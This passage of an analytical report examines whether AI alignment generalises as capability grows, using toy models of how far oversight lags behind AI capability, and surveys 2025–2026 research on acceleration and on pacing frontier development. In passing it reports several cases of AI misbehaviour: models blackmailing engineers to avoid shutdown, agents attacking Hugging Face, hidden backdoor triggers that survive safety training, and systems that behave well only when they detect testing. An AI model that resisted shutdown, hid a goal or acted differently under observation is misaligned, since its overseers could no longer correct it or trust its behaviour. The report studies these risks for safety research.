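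He also says in advance that AI systems that answer moral questions well would not reassure him, since he expects them to do well on such measures before the turn. This makes his view hard to test early, which he calls inconvenient. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* offers a more specific mechanism. Neural network training favours simple solutions, which helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations more than it helps acting in line with human values.

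### More features than examples

Linear regression gives an exact version of the fixed-data argument. Suppose an outcome is a weighted sum of p features, and a learner has to find the true weights from n random examples without noise. If p is larger than n, infinitely many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly. The minimum-norm rule picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) notes that gradient descent, the standard training method, finds this solution if it starts from zero.

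The n examples reveal the true coefficients along only n of the p possible directions, and the rule assumes zero along the rest. If the features are independent and equally variable, the expected share of the true coefficients that the learner recovers is

n/p.

Hastie and colleagues derive the matching expected squared error on a new example, r²(1 − n/p), where r² is the sum of the squared true coefficients.

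With 100 examples, the learner recovers half of the truth if there are 200 features, a tenth if there are 1,000, and a ten-thousandth if there are a million. The share goes to 0 as the number of features, p, goes to infinity with the number of examples, n, fixed. If n grows with p fixed, the learner recovers everything once n reaches p. If both grow with p = cn and c above 1, the share stays at 1/c, so the scaling variable is p/n. The learner fits its training examples perfectly in all these cases, so its training score doesn't show how much of the truth it has recovered.

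Hastie and colleagues find that, with noisy data and in the limit of large n and p, the error goes to infinity as p/n approaches 1 but is finite on either side.

To apply this to AI, we have to read p as the number of goals or rules a learner can represent, and assume that a more capable learner can represent more. The example also leaves out the learner's prior, which is whatever makes it favour some solutions over others before it sees the data. The minimum-norm rule treats every feature alike. If a prior instead limits the learner to the 50 particular features that matter, 100 examples are enough to recover everything, however large p is.

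Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, similarly contrast randomly chosen features with a "prescient" choice that takes the best ones first. Extra features can help even when the best aren't taken first. Hastie and colleagues consider a case in which the outcome depends on a few hidden variables, and every feature is a noisy reading of them. Each new feature adds information about those variables, and for natural choices of the model's settings the error keeps falling as p/n goes to infinity. Hastie and colleagues add that real networks learn their own features, which could change the results significantly.

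### The same data with different priors

This report applies the same algebra to CoinRun. One feature stands for "towards the coin" and another for "towards the end of the level". The true coefficients are 1 and 0, but the two features are equal in every training example, so any two coefficients that add up to 1 fit perfectly. The minimum-norm rule chooses a half for each. A million more levels of the same kind wouldn't change this, but a single example in which the features differ would give the true coefficients. The amount of data should therefore be measured here by the number of examples that separate one goal from another, rather than by the total number.

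A prior can also determine the coefficients when the data do not. If the rule penalises the second coefficient k times as heavily as the first, the coin gets a coefficient of k/(1 + k), which is 0.9 when k is 9 and 0.1 when k is 1/9. The data are the same in both cases, so the prior determines which goal the learner mostly acquires.

Researchers at Anthropic have shown this effect in language models. They wrote two specifications of a model's values that explained the same cheese preferences differently, one by a concern for affordability and the other by a liking for American culture. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on identical examples of the cheese preferences. In other areas, such as art and transport, each copy generalised to the value in its own specification.

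This partly answers Soares. One dataset may leave the goal a free parameter, but developers can influence it by other means. The experiment doesn't test whether that influence would survive a large jump in capability.

### Unlimited computing power and fixed text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how well a language model could predict text if its training data were limited to 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) but its computing power were unlimited. They measured loss on new text, which is lower when the model predicts better, and did not study models' goals.

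The standard method is to repeat the data and enlarge the model. Beyond a certain point, both made the loss worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Tuning the weight decay, a penalty that pulls a network's parameters towards zero, reversed the trend. With a penalty about 30 times the usual one, larger models did better at every size tested. The researchers also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models.

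| Method with 200 million tokens | Best loss |
|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number and size of models | 3.17 |

The last three values are extrapolations from models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and groups of up to five. Whether a larger learner does better or worse on the same data therefore depends on both the training method and the data. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard method would need about five times as much text to match the last row. Fixed data still limit performance, since their fitted curves suggest a loss of about 1.9 with unlimited text.

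The last row involves two limits, and Kim and colleagues point out that their order doesn't matter if the loss falls whenever either the number or the size of the models grows with the other held fixed. This is because a decreasing quantity that is bounded below approaches its greatest lower bound, and the greatest lower bound over both variables is the same whichever limit is taken first. The first toy function, x/(x + y), doesn't meet the condition on the loss because it rises with x and falls with y.

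The same reasoning applies to capability and alignment data. If a more capable model never behaves worse after training on the same data, and more data never make a given model behave worse, the two limits commute. Behaviour may then stop improving while the data stay fixed, but added capability doesn't make it worse. A constant rate of bad behaviour could still do more harm in a more capable system. If more capable models do behave worse after training on the same data, as in the plain regression example, the order of the limits can matter.

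### Larger models and the same alignment data

Some experiments suggest that larger models are better at working out what people want from a few examples. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave people and models six classification tasks with ambiguous instructions or examples. Only models that were both large (up to 175 billion parameters) and trained on human feedback identified the intended task about as well as people did, or better.

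Canale measured how much training it takes to correct a fault in models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The compute needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size. For risky dispositions that the models stated, it grew as the 0.48th power of size, so a model 144 times as large needed about 11 times as much. Compute per example rises roughly in proportion to size, which implies the larger models needed fewer examples. But the compute needed rose more steeply at the top of the range, so the number of examples may not keep falling. The study was a pilot on one family of models, with a partial replication on a second.

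Canale's test of a hidden fault resembles the two-feature example. He trained models to misbehave in response to a particular trigger. When the corrective data included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the fault, but when the data left it out, the fault remained after safety training at four of the five model sizes.

Other results support the less reassuring view that larger models simply fit the training signal better, whatever it contains. Canale cites one finding that, among models trained only to predict text, the largest were the least truthful, and another that larger models were more accurate on a truthfulness test when the prompt called for helpful, honest and harmless answers. The two findings are compatible if larger models are better both at reproducing human error and at following a cue about what people want.

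*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave well beyond that task. The effect was consistent in only 2 of 12 open models and was concentrated in models above 200 billion parameters. Its severity correlated with model size at 0.67. Larger models may draw broader lessons from narrow data, which would be useful or harmful depending on whether the data suggest good or bad conduct. Stopping the training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance.

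Work at the AI companies suggests that the choice of data matters more than its quantity. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) followed up earlier tests in which models facing fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic reports that training on 3 million tokens in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice improved behaviour as much as training on a dataset 28 times larger that was closer to the test.

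*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) compares 1,601 training methods that AI agents devised to mitigate ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy. For seven of the ten, the amount of training data a method used barely correlated with its score. The methods also differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that adding data to a given method wouldn't help. According to Anthropic, the strongest methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they were developed for. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude Sonnet 5 devised training for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the trained model scored nearly as well as Anthropic's production models. Both gaps are much smaller than the one Soares has in mind.

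OpenAI reports that devoting a small share of training to beneficial traits improved behaviour well beyond the training examples. Scores on those traits also rose from o3, released in April 2025, to GPT-5.5 Thinking a year later. That rise doesn't isolate the effect of capability, because OpenAI's training changed over the same period.

Both accounts also predict rising scores. Shah and colleagues share MIRI's concern that a very capable system with the wrong goal may behave well throughout training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation. Moving the coin revealed the wrong goal in the simple CoinRun agents, but it might not do so in a system that could tell it was being tested.

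Although it ends up mostly pessimistic, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* also sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. The review traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will act on their own and how much people will supervise them. When a system behaves badly in an unfamiliar situation, supervisors can add new training data, provided they notice and can still correct the system. The training data are closest to fixed when a system acts for a long time without supervision.

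## Which path AI development is following

People who notice that a system behaves badly in unfamiliar situations need time to retrain it. How much time they have depends partly on takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

Different takeoff speeds correspond to different paths. If capability jumps, the overseer has no time to change, so the arguments that hold the overseer fixed apply. If capability rises gradually, the overseer can improve too, and the outcome depends on how far it lags behind the AI.

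### An overseer that lags behind

A simple model, made for this report, shows how the growth rate matters. Suppose that AI capability doubles every T months, and that overseers need L months to catch up with any given level of it, because they have to study the new systems and build tools for them. The overseer's ability today then equals the AI's capability L months ago, so the AI is ahead by a factor of

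2^(L/T).

| Capability doubles every | AI's lead if overseers are 3 months behind | AI's lead if overseers are 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 2 months | 2.8 | 8 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 |

At a steady growth rate, the lead, measured as a ratio, stays the same however capable the AI becomes. This is a joint limit along a path y = cx, where the lag L divided by the growth timescale T determines c. Doubling the growth rate squares the lead unless the lag also gets shorter.

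The result is different if capability's doubling time keeps shrinking. Suppose capability equals 1 divided by the number of months left before some date. With a six-month lag, the AI is twice as capable as its overseer six months before the date, 7 times as capable one month before, and about 180 times as capable one day before. The AI's capability goes to infinity, but the overseer's never exceeds 1/6. The AI's lead therefore grows without limit, as it would with a fixed overseer, even though the curve has no jump and the overseer keeps improving. No real system would follow such a curve to the end, but the lead becomes large as soon as the doubling time is much shorter than the lag.

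### Arguments about a jump

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design could use each improvement to find the next, so a single project might overtake the rest of the world within weeks or hours. Hanson expected many developers to make improvements and to copy and trade them, as they do with other technologies, which would keep any single system from getting far ahead. He also thought growth could become extremely fast, but for the whole economy at once. They therefore disagreed mainly about whether everything that might restrain an AI system stays fixed while the system grows. Yudkowsky's picture assumes it does, but in Hanson's the people who check AI systems can buy better tools too.

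So far the leading developers have stayed close together. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind the United States, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they couldn't follow American work. By that estimate, copying roughly halves the gap, which supports Hanson's view. But two companies can keep pace with each other while neither can reliably check what its own newest model is doing.

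Some people expect a jump because they believe general intelligence is all-or-nothing. Their main analogy is Turing completeness, the property that lets a computer run any program, given enough time and memory. A machine either has it or lacks it. They argue that human thought has a similar property because people can form a working idea of almost anything, from a market to a quantum field, and use it to plan. In their view, an AI without this property relies on a huge but fixed stock of skills, while an AI with it can devise new ones. Monitoring tools built for the first kind of AI would stop working once an AI gained the property.

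On this view, capability need not jump when the property appears. The first general system might be weak, just as humans spent thousands of years as hunter-gatherers before they built cities. Researchers could in principle study the system while it was weak. However, most of its performance would still come from its old skills, so they would mostly learn about those and might not notice that anything had changed.

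Turing completeness can also be used against the argument. Computers crossed that threshold decades ago, and combining them with fully general planning methods did not by itself make them very capable. A computer's usefulness depends mostly on its speed, memory and software, which improve gradually.

A threshold can also have dramatic effects when the underlying quantity changes smoothly. Suppose each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce r further improvements of the same size. One improvement then leads to a total of 1 + r + r² + … improvements, which is 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9 and infinite when r reaches 1. If r rises steadily towards 1, the total grows slowly for a long time and then very fast.

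Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to the safety of artificial general intelligence relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general capability won't make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort rise gradually. Developers can then test their safety methods on each generation of systems and repair them before the next. The assumption ties capability to inputs rather than dates. AI systems that do research are themselves an input, and Google DeepMind accepts that they might accelerate progress. Capability could therefore follow the accelerating curve above, on which a lagging overseer is in effect fixed, without breaking the assumption.

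### How fast capability is growing

METR's latest update, from November 2026, concerns the skills that AI needs to do AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these skills are also getting harder to measure. METR's main measure has been the 50% time horizon, which its researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and had been doubling about every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse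 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing evaluations is oversight work. If AI improves faster at programming than at designing evaluations, it will speed up the development of the overseen system more than that of the overseer.

Two weeks earlier, METR had published the most direct estimate so far of whether progress is accelerating. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work inside the company, with access to data on unreleased models. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

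The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4.

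That uncertainty has large consequences in the lag model. If capability had been doubling every four months and overseers were six months behind, the AI's lead would be 2.8. It would rise to 3.9 if growth became 1.3 times as fast, to 8 if growth became twice as fast, and to 23 if growth became three times as fast.

METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it is very unsure of that number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But progress could speed up again as AI takes over more of the research.

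Other measures of AI's effect are much larger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treats as very weak evidence. A calculation made for this report shows how a twelvefold gain could coexist with a twofold one. If AI makes research 12 times as fast except for a share s that it can't speed up, such as waiting for experiments, the overall speed-up is

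1/(s + (1 − s)/12).

This equals 2 when s is about 45%. With s fixed at that level, even an infinitely fast assistant would raise the overall speed-up only to 2.2. Acceleration would stall unless s shrank, just as the overseer in the earlier review-time calculation falls behind unless the human share shrinks. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

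Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse.

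Whether capability appears to jump or climb also depends on which models you include. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be explained by one step up, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with no other change in the growth rate. The unreleased models rule out that explanation and suggest sustained acceleration, but people outside the companies normally see only the public ones.

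Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that judging whether a model was a big leap or a small step requires a measure on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same difference in temperature. No such measure of AI capability exists. A true discontinuity would show up on any continuous scale, but acceleration might not. For example, a quantity that doubles every year is a steepening curve on an ordinary scale but a straight line on a logarithmic one.

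Data from inside AI companies suggest that AI's ability to do everyday work is growing more slowly than benchmarks indicate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time. That length grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam thinks benchmarks favour well-defined tasks because a program has to be able to score the results.

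OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) still reports substantial progress. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied greatly with the kind of work, and was 79% on tasks that involved monitoring a training run but 25% on those that involved writing code to serve models to users. So the agents' abilities don't have a single growth rate to compare with the overseer's, and a company could lose its ability to check one kind of work long before another.

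### Whether oversight is keeping up

The strongest recent evidence that oversight can grow with capability is Anthropic's August 2026 study, in which AI agents found ways to mitigate all ten alignment failures they worked on. But people had already identified and described each failure, and the agents could test their methods against known measures. METR finds that AI is improving fastest at checkable tasks like these. Discovering a failure that nobody has described is closer to designing a new evaluation, which the models in METR's update did badly.

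Developers are also assigning more people to the problem. OpenAI says its researchers' documented working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. Growth accelerated after July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. However, working time measures effort and is only weak evidence of how much oversight improved.

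An overseer's ability can also fall. Many monitoring methods rely on reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. Overseers would have to find other methods just to regain the ability they had lost. The lag model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that overseers eventually catch up with every level of capability.

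Capability and oversight are also measured in different units: capability in index points, hours of human work or success rates, and oversight in weeks of effort, failures mitigated or how easily people can follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on one class of tasks in seven months while safety work rose by 77% in eight, but dividing one number by the other would be meaningless. Even two growth rates on a common scale would not show which path AI development is following, because a long chain of overseers works only if the chance of failure shrinks fast enough from one step to the next.

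Therefore, nobody knows the ratio of capability to oversight, or whether it is rising. A more direct test would be to play the same oversight games with each new generation of models, using the best overseer available at the time, and see whether the overseer's success rate changes. Another would be to estimate the lag L by recording how long developers take to detect and fix each new kind of misbehaviour after it first appears. It would be a warning if L shrank more slowly than capability's doubling time did.

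### Attempts to slow capability

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed changing the path by having developers improve capabilities more slowly, so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". His reasons are recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, and the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents could do far more damage if they were more capable and no better aligned.

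The proposal has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei says pacing does not mean halting training.

He thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. With today's models, he believes, an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the lag model, he claims that more time would shorten L as well as lengthen T. MIRI would disagree, because it holds that many of the problems of superintelligence don't appear in weaker systems.

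Other heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, welcomed the essay, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce the public's exposure to AI that nobody can check, but the gap between a company's best model and its overseers would keep growing.

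Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the proposal comes from the company that is winning. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had already doubted Anthropic's motives. After the company suggested an international mechanism for slowing AI earlier in the year, he told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

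Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported in September that the company had paused training of those models until it had more safeguards. Neither pause delayed new products for long. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days of one another in November, including GPT-6.2 Astra.

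Anthropic went further on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which Amodei calls for laws requiring risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The laws would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and pace frontier development more generally. He still considers a complete stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

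Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the company used the delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models.

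In the lag model, a single delay has only a temporary effect unless it shortens the lag. Suppose again that capability doubles every four months and overseers are six months behind. If capability stops growing for six weeks while the overseers keep working, the AI's lead falls from 2.8 to 2.2, but it returns to 2.8 within six months of the restart. If the overseers use the time to cut their lag to five months, the lead settles at 2.4 instead. The real delay applies only to pretraining, so Anthropic's capabilities may keep improving in other ways during those weeks.

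A lasting change in the growth rate would have more effect. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses an advanced new model to help build the next ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. METR's report describes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. A rough guess from those dates is that a new model arrives every six weeks. If so, and if all work on its successor stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would slow progress by a quarter, a 60-day wait by 59% and a 90-day wait by 68%. These figures are upper limits, since researchers can keep working with the older models.

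Outsiders also need a way to tell whether a company is keeping to the limit. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes the embedded evaluators but says companies are not giving them everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it should fall as models improve. Tracking it could help show how fast one company's capability is growing, but would not measure that company's oversight.

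ChinaTalk distinguishes restrictions on computing power, or on the use of AI in research, from rules that make companies wait longer before releasing finished models. Only the restrictions slow the growth of capability. A longer wait gives testers more time with each model, but developers can use that model internally to build the next one in the meantime.

ChinaTalk also examines the common objection that a slower United States would let China take the lead. Chinese developers learn from American models and methods, so slower American progress would give them less to learn from. Restrictions would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, while release delays would probably preserve the lead and might widen it. If that is right, one country could slow the growth of frontier capability without first reaching an agreement with its main rival.
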